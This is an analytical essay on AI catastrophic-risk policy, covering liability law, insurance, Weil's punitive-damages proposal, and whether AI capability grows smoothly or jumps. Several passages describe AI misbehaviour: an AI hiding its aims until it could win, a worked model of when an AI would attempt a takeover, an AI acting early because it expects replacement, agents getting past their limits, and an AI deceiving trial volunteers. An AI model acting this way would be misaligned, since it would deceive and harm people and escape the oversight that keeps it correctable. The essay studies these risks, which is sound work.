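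Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy nearly $14 trillion. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $3 billion a year would halve the company's chance of causing that harm.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
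| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected yearly loss without the measure | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the measure | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly benefit of the measure | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Result of buying it | Gains $2 billion | Loses $2.5 billion |

Society should want the measure, but the company would not buy it, because the measure would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $6 trillion.

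The figures assume *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that a negligence rule can lead a company that couldn't pay in full to take more care, because taking reasonable care removes its liability. In the example, buying the measure would then save the company the whole $1 billion a year instead of half. That still wouldn't justify spending $3 billion, but a measure costing $0.8 billion would be worth buying under negligence and not under strict liability.

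This advantage depends on a court being able to define reasonable care. That is fairly easy for a lorry's brakes, but very hard for an AI model whose builders can't explain why it misbehaves.

The judgment-proof problem also affects whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only the $100 million. The AI company in the table would likewise find its business worthwhile if it earned $2 billion a year, even though the expected harm is $10 billion.

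Real executives and their employees care about more than expected losses. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Their conscience may restrain a company where its finances don't, but the reassuring precedent relies on a different safeguard.

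### Nuclear operators, oil shippers and banks

Companies outside AI can also cause more harm than their assets would cover. Shavell's examples are nightclub fires, drugs with harmful side effects, oil spills and releases of radioactive material. Governments have dealt with this problem several times.

American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million and had the government pay the part that insurance did not cover. The Act made sure that victims would get something, but it also meant the utility would never bear most of the cost of the worst accident.

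Congress later shifted the burden onto the industry. Each operator must now buy about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $16 billion in total. This gives them a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, though fear of tighter regulation was probably a stronger motive than shared liability.

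If AI companies had a pool of that size, its $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion disaster. An uncapped pool would do much better. Six companies, each worth $1 trillion and each liable for the others' accidents, would have $6 trillion at stake, and the $3 billion measure would just break even for them as a group. But the companies would have to trust each other enough to let rivals inspect their work.

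Japan made nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, without any cap, but required TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, to carry only 120 billion yen of insurance. The government later put the total cost of the 2011 accident at more than 20 trillion yen, which TEPCO could not have paid alone, however strict the law. The government lent the company huge sums and took control of it in 2012.

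Oil shipping had a simpler version of the problem. The tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, belonged to a company set up to hold ships. Under American law, the company could claim that its liability was limited to the value of what remained of the vessel, which was one lifeboat worth about $50. Britain and France recovered £3 million only after seizing a sister ship. Governments then agreed on strict liability and compulsory insurance for tankers, and later on a compensation fund paid for by oil importers. Spills of more than 7 tonnes fell from about 79 a year in the 1970s to about 6 in the 2010s. The liability rules explain only part of this decline, because governments also required safer tankers and inspected them in port.

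Banks can lose far more than their owners have invested, and in 2008 taxpayers covered part of the difference. Regulators therefore make a bank's owners put up a minimum amount of their own money. Shavell points out that this remedy can shut out careful firms with few assets.

Market pressure and ordinary lawsuits were not enough to keep nuclear power, oil tankers or banking safe, so AI's novelty is the wrong reason to doubt that market pressure can control it. Those industries are a much better precedent for compulsory insurance and regulation than for leaving safety to competition.

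### Whether insurance could do the work

Compulsory insurance could give the company in the table a reason to buy the safety measure. An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion would have to charge at least $10 billion a year, but could charge $5 billion if the company bought the measure. The company would then save $5 billion in premiums by spending $3 billion on safety.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company is being careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that required insurance tends to improve a company's incentives when insurers can observe its care, and to weaken them when they can't. In his earlier model, a fully insured company takes no care if its insurer can't observe it, because the premium stays the same whatever the company does. An insurer can check whether a building has sprinklers, but even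 developers can't check whether a model secretly misbehaves. The evaluators now working inside some companies could give insurers some information, though.

The insurers would be judgment-proof as well. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital combined, so they couldn't pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI-related claims from policies they sell to businesses, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company,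 but not a fault in a widely used AI that caused thousands of losses at once.

Pessimists and optimists can both cite insurers' AI exclusions. The exclusions show that insurers regard AI as a serious risk they can't yet price. They also leave companies to pay ordinary claims themselves, which gives those companies more reason to be careful, as long as the claims are small enough to pay.

### AI liability law in 2026

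Most American claims against AI companies still rest on general law, such as negligence, product liability and consumer protection. In January 2026, California also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously, and it allowed people harmed by certain failures of companion chatbots to sue the operator.

The European Commission withdrew a proposal on AI liability in 2025. But the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. These rules would do little about an accident during training, before any product is on the market.

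California's suit against OpenAI is the closest to the pessimists' concerns. The state sued in November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards, and it cited the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit challenges how a company develops AI, not only a product that hurt its users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, also opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

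On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test carry out a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

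The FTC can get documents that a private plaintiff might never see, and it doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. But its powers over unfair and deceptive acts are better suited to a company that misled its customers than to one that put the whole world at a small risk. It can usually collect civil penalties only when a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. The investigation may therefore do more to reveal what happened than to make the companies pay.

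### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way for courts to make companies pay for disasters that have not happened. His proposal responds to two faults in present law, which he describes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. First, a victim usually has to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the AI doesn't count as one. Second, if the harm is large enough, the company will be bankrupt or no court will be left to hear the case.

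He recommends strict liability to address the first fault. Courts already apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. Victims would no longer have to explain what a developer should have done differently, which helps a lot when nobody knows how to make a model reliable. However, strict liability doesn't give the company more money to pay damages, so it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

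Weil would address the second fault with *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensating the victim. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives some people into taking part, and several of them fall ill. The company compensates them, but the same flaw in the system might have caused far worse harm. Weil would make the company pay for that risk too, while it is still able to.

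In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* he gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm for which no court could make the company pay. *C*ₚ is this plaintiff's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensation the company should expect to owe. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average of that figure over all the injuries. *E* is 1 if halving the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10 percent.

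Weil's example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If we count each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use when they assess safety rules, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and *N*, a millionth of that, would be $80 billion. A plaintiff with an average injury who received $1 million of the $100 million in total compensation would get another $800 million.

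Weil recognises that a company facing huge awards after small accidents might learn to prevent those accidents and leave the catastrophic risk alone, which would also remove the warnings that small accidents provide. The last part of the formula weights each award by *E*, which is meant to charge a company most for the injuries most closely connected to a catastrophe, but it doesn't remove the temptation to hide an accident.

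American courts could not easily adopt this proposal. Punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the example above requires 800 times. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to adopt his scheme, but a statute would also have to satisfy the Constitution.

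People also object that juries can't estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil admits this is a formidable problem but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He is right, but a regulator can act on a rough estimate by requiring a precaution. A jury would have to turn its estimate into a sum of money, so an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high.

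### What each remedy does about extinction

Weil says that no one can sue after human extinction. His scheme tries to collect the money beforehand, so it depends on a smaller, related harm occurring first. In the worked example, the company creates about $10 billion of expected harm a year. If a related harm occurs on average once in ten years, an award of $100 billion, which the company can afford, makes its expected payments equal the expected harm. If one occurs only once in a thousand years, the award would have to be $10 trillion, which the company couldn't pay, so it is judgment-proof again. For a company worth $1 trillion, the scheme works only if a related harm occurs at least about once a century.

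Weil accepts much of this. In a reply to a comment on his proposal, he wrote that it wouldn't work very well if the people running AI companies expected warning shots to be rare. The July attack on Hugging Face is a fairly good candidate for the sort of harm his proposal depends on. But if an AI behaved well until it could win, courts would never have the chance to award damages.

The size of the risk also limits the scheme. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a trillion-dollar company could not pay for a risk above about 1 in 80,000. MacAskill puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI as a whole at 1 in 100 or higher. If he is roughly right, the first serious award would bankrupt the company, and the threat of it would work more like a ban than a price.

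| Remedy | A $10 trillion disaster that people survive | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company loses at most what it owns | Nobody sues |
| Compulsory insurance | Helps, but insurers can cover only a small part | Nobody claims, so an insurer has no reason to charge for the risk |
| A shared pool, as under Price-Anderson | Helps if the companies have enough at stake and can inspect each other | Nobody collects |
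| Weil's punitive damages | Work if smaller related harms come at least about once a century | Work only if such harms come first and the risk is tiny |

The insurance row may look surprising, because Weil also proposes requiring developers to have liability insurance before they train or release powerful systems. He hopes that a cautious insurer would refuse to cover a reckless company. But an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, and it would never pay one for extinction. It would have a reason to care about that risk only if the carelessness that raised it also made smaller claims more likely.

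The owners and managers of an AI company would die with everyone else if their AI caused human extinction, so they have a reason to prevent it even without legal liability. That reason is much too weak. American loggers accept about a 0.1 percent chance of dying at work each year for ordinary wages. An executive might accept the same annual chance of extinction for an enormous fortune, although with 8 billion people at risk it amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year.

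That leaves rules that apply before any harm occurs. Shavell includes safety regulation among his remedies, but notes that a regulator has to know which precautions to require, and that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. On November 30 Amodei proposed rules of this kind for the United States, including compulsory risk assessments and audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, and a government power to block training or release. Eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject, Congress had passed no new law, according to Ya Libnan.

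David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford fixed costs that would bankrupt a start-up. He has a point about the many small firms that adapt models for narrow business uses, since they could hardly cause a catastrophe. But where a small firm could cause one, Shavell's argument works against Sacks, because a start-up with $50 million has even less to lose in court than a company worth $1 trillion.

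## How smoothly AI capability grows, and why the other disputes depend on it

Rules that apply before any harm occurs are useful only if somebody passes them in time. Insurers, inspectors and crash investigators also need time. How much they get depends on how much more capable each AI system is than the last and how soon the next one arrives.

*Continuity* means that capability grows along a trend, with no large jump between successive systems. Several critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* think its argument fails if growth is continuous, but its defenders think the argument would still hold.

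### Whether "one chance" needs a sudden jump

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets one chance to align a superintelligence and so can't learn from its mistakes. Collier objects that this relies on a claim their book never defends, that present AI systems are too different from a superintelligence for studying them to teach us anything. She argues that if progress is "slow and continuous, or even relatively fast and continuous", people will have more than one chance. She says the book gives only two sentences to *fast takeoff*, a rapid climb from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intellect of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she thinks it has already spent plenty of time there.

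Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, finds the book too "binary". Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects different skills to pass human level at different times, so that no single model takes AI from human to superhuman. He thinks people will trust AI with hours of work, then days, then months, and will see its failures grow as they do. If people explain those failures away, he says, humanity will have had many chances and missed them all.

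MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025), a forum post, quotes his review at length along with other reviewers' versions of this objection. He considers large, sudden leaps unlikely, though he thinks AI could go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years. He would ask whether people can align a system slightly below human level, then whether people and that system together can align the next one, and so on.

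Defenders of the book reply that it doesn't assume a jump. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), points out that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover story, has no intelligence explosion until it already controls the planet. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers spot too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Experience from earlier space missions would help, but it wouldn't allow a second attempt.

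Yudkowsky replies to Barak that the important gap lies between a time when people can observe their failures and a time when "failure kills the observer". Even if the crossing is gradual, he argues, methods that worked before it must still work afterward. In *Irretrievability* he notes that France fell even though the German battalions crossed the border one after another, and that the Mars Observer was lost even though it travelled to Mars gradually.

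The battalion example shows that gradual change is not necessarily safe, but it relies on the battalions crossing quickly. If one had crossed each year, France would have had time to extend its forts. The example therefore counters the claim that gradual progress is safe, but not the claim that AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes.

In a comment under Harms's essay, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to say the argument requires an intelligence explosion. But she still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, because Sable thinks for one night and comes out able to defeat its safeguards. She claims only that gradual progress might save us, whereas the book sets out to show that no current plan can work. Harms agreed that the book fails to prove that disaster is certain.

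She also doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI surpasses human experts but still can't take over, and she thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people respond.

One commenter defended Sable's overnight change as fairly ordinary. The story gives Sable three technical advances at once, and he thought some real models had differed from their predecessors by about as much, though he conceded that reality would probably be a bit smoother. Another commenter noted that oversight of Sable fails because Sable starts thinking in a new way, which a more continuous story might have avoided.

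Collier seems right that the book's near-certainty needs a further premise, but that premise doesn't have to be a jump in ability. A system whose ability grew smoothly could still change its behaviour suddenly once it judged that it could win.

### Continuity, speed and visible thresholds

Continuity, speed and the visibility of a threshold are separate questions, though people in this debate often treat them as one. The first nuclear reactor shows how they differ. Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. Each layer made a chain reaction slightly easier to sustain, so progress was continuous. The reaction could keep itself going only if each generation of neutrons produced at least as many in the next, and Fermi used measurements on the growing pile to work out which layer would be enough. On 2 December his team drew out the last control rod in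 small steps while he compared the instruments with his calculations, and everyone there knew when they had crossed the threshold.

Without those measurements, the team could have added the same layers and crossed the line unexpectedly. AI developers are closer to that position, because they can rank models by ability but can't calculate which one will be the first able to disempower people.

Growth can also be both continuous and very fast. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2008 for expecting a fast, sudden takeoff also support a fast, continuous one. It describes two main reasons for expecting a discontinuous jump. Some AI systems might make a few improvements to themselves and then stall, while slightly better ones keep improving. Or capability might jump once a system gains the last component needed for general intelligence.

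Smooth growth helps most when signs of danger appear early. According to *Continuity assumptions*, if growth is smooth, developers would probably see the early, clumsy deception that Marks hopes to study, and they could also use it to convince doubters. If the AI's abilities began to rise more steeply, developers could notice and slow down.

This fails if an AI hides its aims too well. A commenter on Barak's post imagined that systems above some level of ability can always conceal their intentions, but can take over only at a much higher level. Developers could then study deceptive systems only below the first level, and those systems would be unusual because they got caught. Barak doubts that a model would care only about a takeover, identify with later models and wait for one of them to win. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations, so people would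 see it well before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued good behaviour at 10. It would attempt a takeover once it thought its chance of success was above 10 percent. If it valued good behaviour at 90, it would wait until it thought the chance was above 90 percent. Its ability could grow smoothly in both cases, but an attempt at just over 10 percent would probably fail and give people a warning, while one at just over 90 percent would probably succeed.

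An AI might be impatient because it expects its developer to replace it soon, as another commenter on Barak's post noted. A mix of AI systems with different aims would also make an early, clumsy attempt more likely. Smooth growth in capability is therefore more reassuring if many systems each decide for themselves when to act than if they all wait together.

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost despite visible warnings. Engineers had found damaged booster seals after several earlier flights, and some of them argued against launching in the cold. NASA launched anyway, the cold seals let hot gas escape, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven people. A commenter in the forum discussion of discontinuity cites the disaster to show that engineering safety can fail all at once. The failure was sudden, but the evidence of the problem had built up over years.

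### Christiano's forecast and the bet with Yudkowsky

Christiano made the debate's best-known forecast in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this path "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with the alternative. Output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four would take growth of about 19 percent a year.

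Christiano's main reason was competition. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people want it, somebody will build the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is excellent at it. Pessimists sometimes reply that a fairly small change in brains separated humans from chimpanzees and gave humans control of the planet. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying hard to make each AI useful.

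He and Yudkowsky debated the forecast at length in late 2021 without getting much closer to agreement. Yudkowsky expected that people could draw some smooth curves afterwards, but doubted that they could use those curves to predict when the important abilities would arrive. He also thought that regulation and slow-moving institutions could keep AI out of much of the economy until it was too late, so the four-year doubling might never come.

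That is a good objection to using output as the measure, because output depends on adoption as well as capability, and most firms are adopting AI slowly. One company could progress smoothly from today's models to superintelligence while the economy barely changed. Christiano's forecast would then be wrong even though no model had jumped far ahead of its predecessor.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on a narrower bet about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In 2022 Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Christiano had given a sudden takeoff a 30 percent chance in 2018, and he had said that losing the bet might raise his estimate to 50 percent.

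The result shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it is weaker evidence of a jump, because DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal a year earlier.

### How often technologies jumped in the past

AI Impacts, the group where Grace works, looked for jumps in 38 past trends, such as the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Its researchers measured each advance by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once, and counted a jump as large if it was worth at least a century. In 2020 they reported ten large jumps where the earlier trend was clear enough to trust. About 32 percent of the 38 trends contained at least one large jump, and 53 percent contained a jump of some kind.

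The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. But the researchers chose many of the trends because someone thought they might contain a jump, so 32 percent is probably too high for technology in general.

Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram. Yet it killed roughly as many people as the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier. That raid took nearly 300 bombers, so deaths per aircraft also jumped.

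This record supports MacAskill's view that a large jump in AI capability is unlikely, but not so unlikely that we should ignore it. It also raises the question of which measure of AI would show the jump that matters.

### The measurements of 2026

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human needs to do it. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR then corrected its method, which cut recent models' scores by up to 20 percent, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about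 four months.

These figures are good evidence that growth is fast and fairly continuous. But METR warns that its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so it could easily miss a jump beyond that point. Most of the tasks also involve software, and a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that long.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, shows a similar pattern, in which the trend became steeper once and then stayed fairly straight. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has climbed 14 or 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it went from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

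Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, looks much more like a jump. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

A test score can jump even when the underlying skills improve steadily. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

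| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

ARC Prize's real scoring is more complicated, but the arithmetic shows how a model can go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding without any new kind of ability. Epoch's index rose at about its normal rate during the same year. That is only partly reassuring, because a serious cyberattack also takes many steps, so an AI's success rate on the whole attack could rise just as abruptly.

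Astra's score also depended on the software around the model. With features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day. Someone could therefore make a model considerably more capable without retraining it. One commenter in the forum discussion of discontinuity worried that an existing model might become "agenty" overnight, without becoming smarter, if it were given only long-term memory and permission to keep running.

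### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Steady trends could end if AI took over AI research. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Clark, of Anthropic, saw about a 30 percent chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at recent rates. He gives a much larger intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance.

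Others see little sign of acceleration. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads the results on OpenAI's own tests of real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index also hasn't turned sharply upwards, although Anthropic says that Claude now leads a quarter of its AI research. That counts against AI-led research having had a large effect on progress so far. However, Claude's share rose mostly during 2026, and a model released in September might owe little to research that AI led over the summer.

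If MacAskill's best guess is right, growth would still be continuous, but people would have much less time between models. A horizon that now doubles every four months would double about every four to six weeks.

### How many corrections fit into the time

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and that serious danger begins at 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Going from 16 to 512 hours is five doublings, which would take 20 months at the present pace of one every four months. In that time, a laboratory that needs two months to find, fix and retest a fault could do so ten times, but a legislature that needs three years to pass a law and bring it into force could not finish one.

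| Time for the horizon to double | Time from 16 to 512 hours | Two-month laboratory cycles | Three-year legislative cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 6 months | 2 | 0 |
| 89 days | 15 months | 7 | 0 |
| 4 months | 20 months | 10 | 0 |
| 196 days | 32 months | 16 | 0 |
| 1 year | 5 years | 30 | 1 |

The legislature completes a cycle only if the length of tasks AI can do takes more than about seven months to double. At four months per doubling, a law that politicians began to draft when AI could do 16-hour tasks would take effect when AI could do tasks that take about 8,000 hours, or four years of work.

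Lawmakers can do better by giving regulators powers in advance, as they have in aviation. Developers could also get more cycles by slowing down together. A six-week delay by one company, like Anthropic's, is too short to add even one two-month cycle, and the company's rivals may keep going.

The ten laboratory cycles are also less useful than they seem, because each one helps only if the fault is visible and the fix carries over to the next model. OpenAI's agents got past their limits in July 2026, and one of its models did so again in September, so two months may not be enough for a lasting fix. Nobody knows whether 512 hours is the right threshold. If danger begins at 64 hours, only two doublings remain, which leaves eight months and four cycles.

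### How the earlier disputes change

The table is based on the assumption that dangerous behaviour is visible as it develops. If AI systems hide it successfully, the cases in the first two columns become more like the one in the third.

| Dispute | Slow and smooth | Fast and smooth | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Concern can build over years, as it did over CFCs | Warnings come, but governments may respond too late | There may be no warning |
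| Trial and error | Many tries before a critical one | Some tries, mostly inside laboratories | Perhaps none at the new level |
| Lessons from weaker AI | Small gaps, with time to retest | Small gaps, with hurried tests | A large gap |
| Arms control | Time to negotiate and revise limits | Governments must prepare a treaty beforehand | Only existing limits help |
| Aviation and medicines | Investigators and regulators can keep up | Incident reports help more than slow approval | Existing tests may miss the danger |
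| Law | Ordinary legislation can work | Regulators need powers in advance | Only existing rules help |
| Market pressure and lawsuits | Buyers and courts can respond to repeated harms | Models change before cases end | Little effect before the jump |
| Nuclear survival | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Liability for extinction | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

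The optimists' case and Collier's objection are both strongest if AI capability grows slowly and smoothly, because institutions then have time to learn. Even then, people could gradually become so dependent on AI that they could no longer safely remove it. One commenter under Harms's essay expected control to pass to AI gradually, with no single system that people had to get right on the first try. Another replied that the point of no return might come long before anyone noticed a takeover. He observed that little stock-market value had depended on AI five years earlier, but that people now cited the market's dependence on AI as a reason not to ban its development.

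Current measurements best fit fast, smooth growth. Under that kind of growth, trial and error keeps much of its value, but only for people who can act within months, mostly the companies themselves. The independence of outside evaluators then matters more, since nobody else outside the companies would see most of the corrections. That short window also weakens the comparison with the FDA, which took decades and two disasters to gain its present powers.

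A sudden jump in AI capability would support most of the pessimists' reasons for dismissing reassuring precedents, but it would also weaken their preferred remedy. If a new method made AI far more capable on the same chips, inspectors under MIRI's treaty could count every chip correctly and still miss the jump.

The precedents from aviation and medicines depend less on how smoothly AI capability grows when people can survive the harm. Investigators can still examine a faulty medical chatbot after a sudden improvement, provided the company kept its records. But for a disaster that kills everyone, smooth growth makes incident reports more useful, because smaller failures with the same cause are then more likely to come first.

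How quickly AI improves barely affects the case of nuclear survival, because the 81-year record is weak for other reasons. Slower progress would give governments more time to build something like the hotline, but they still wouldn't know how much of the nuclear peace was luck.

Liability for extinction depends even less on how smoothly AI capability grows. Slow growth might bring more of the small, related accidents that Weil's punitive damages depend on, so courts could impose some of the cost earlier. But nobody could sue after an extinction, whether the dangerous model had been developed suddenly or gradually.
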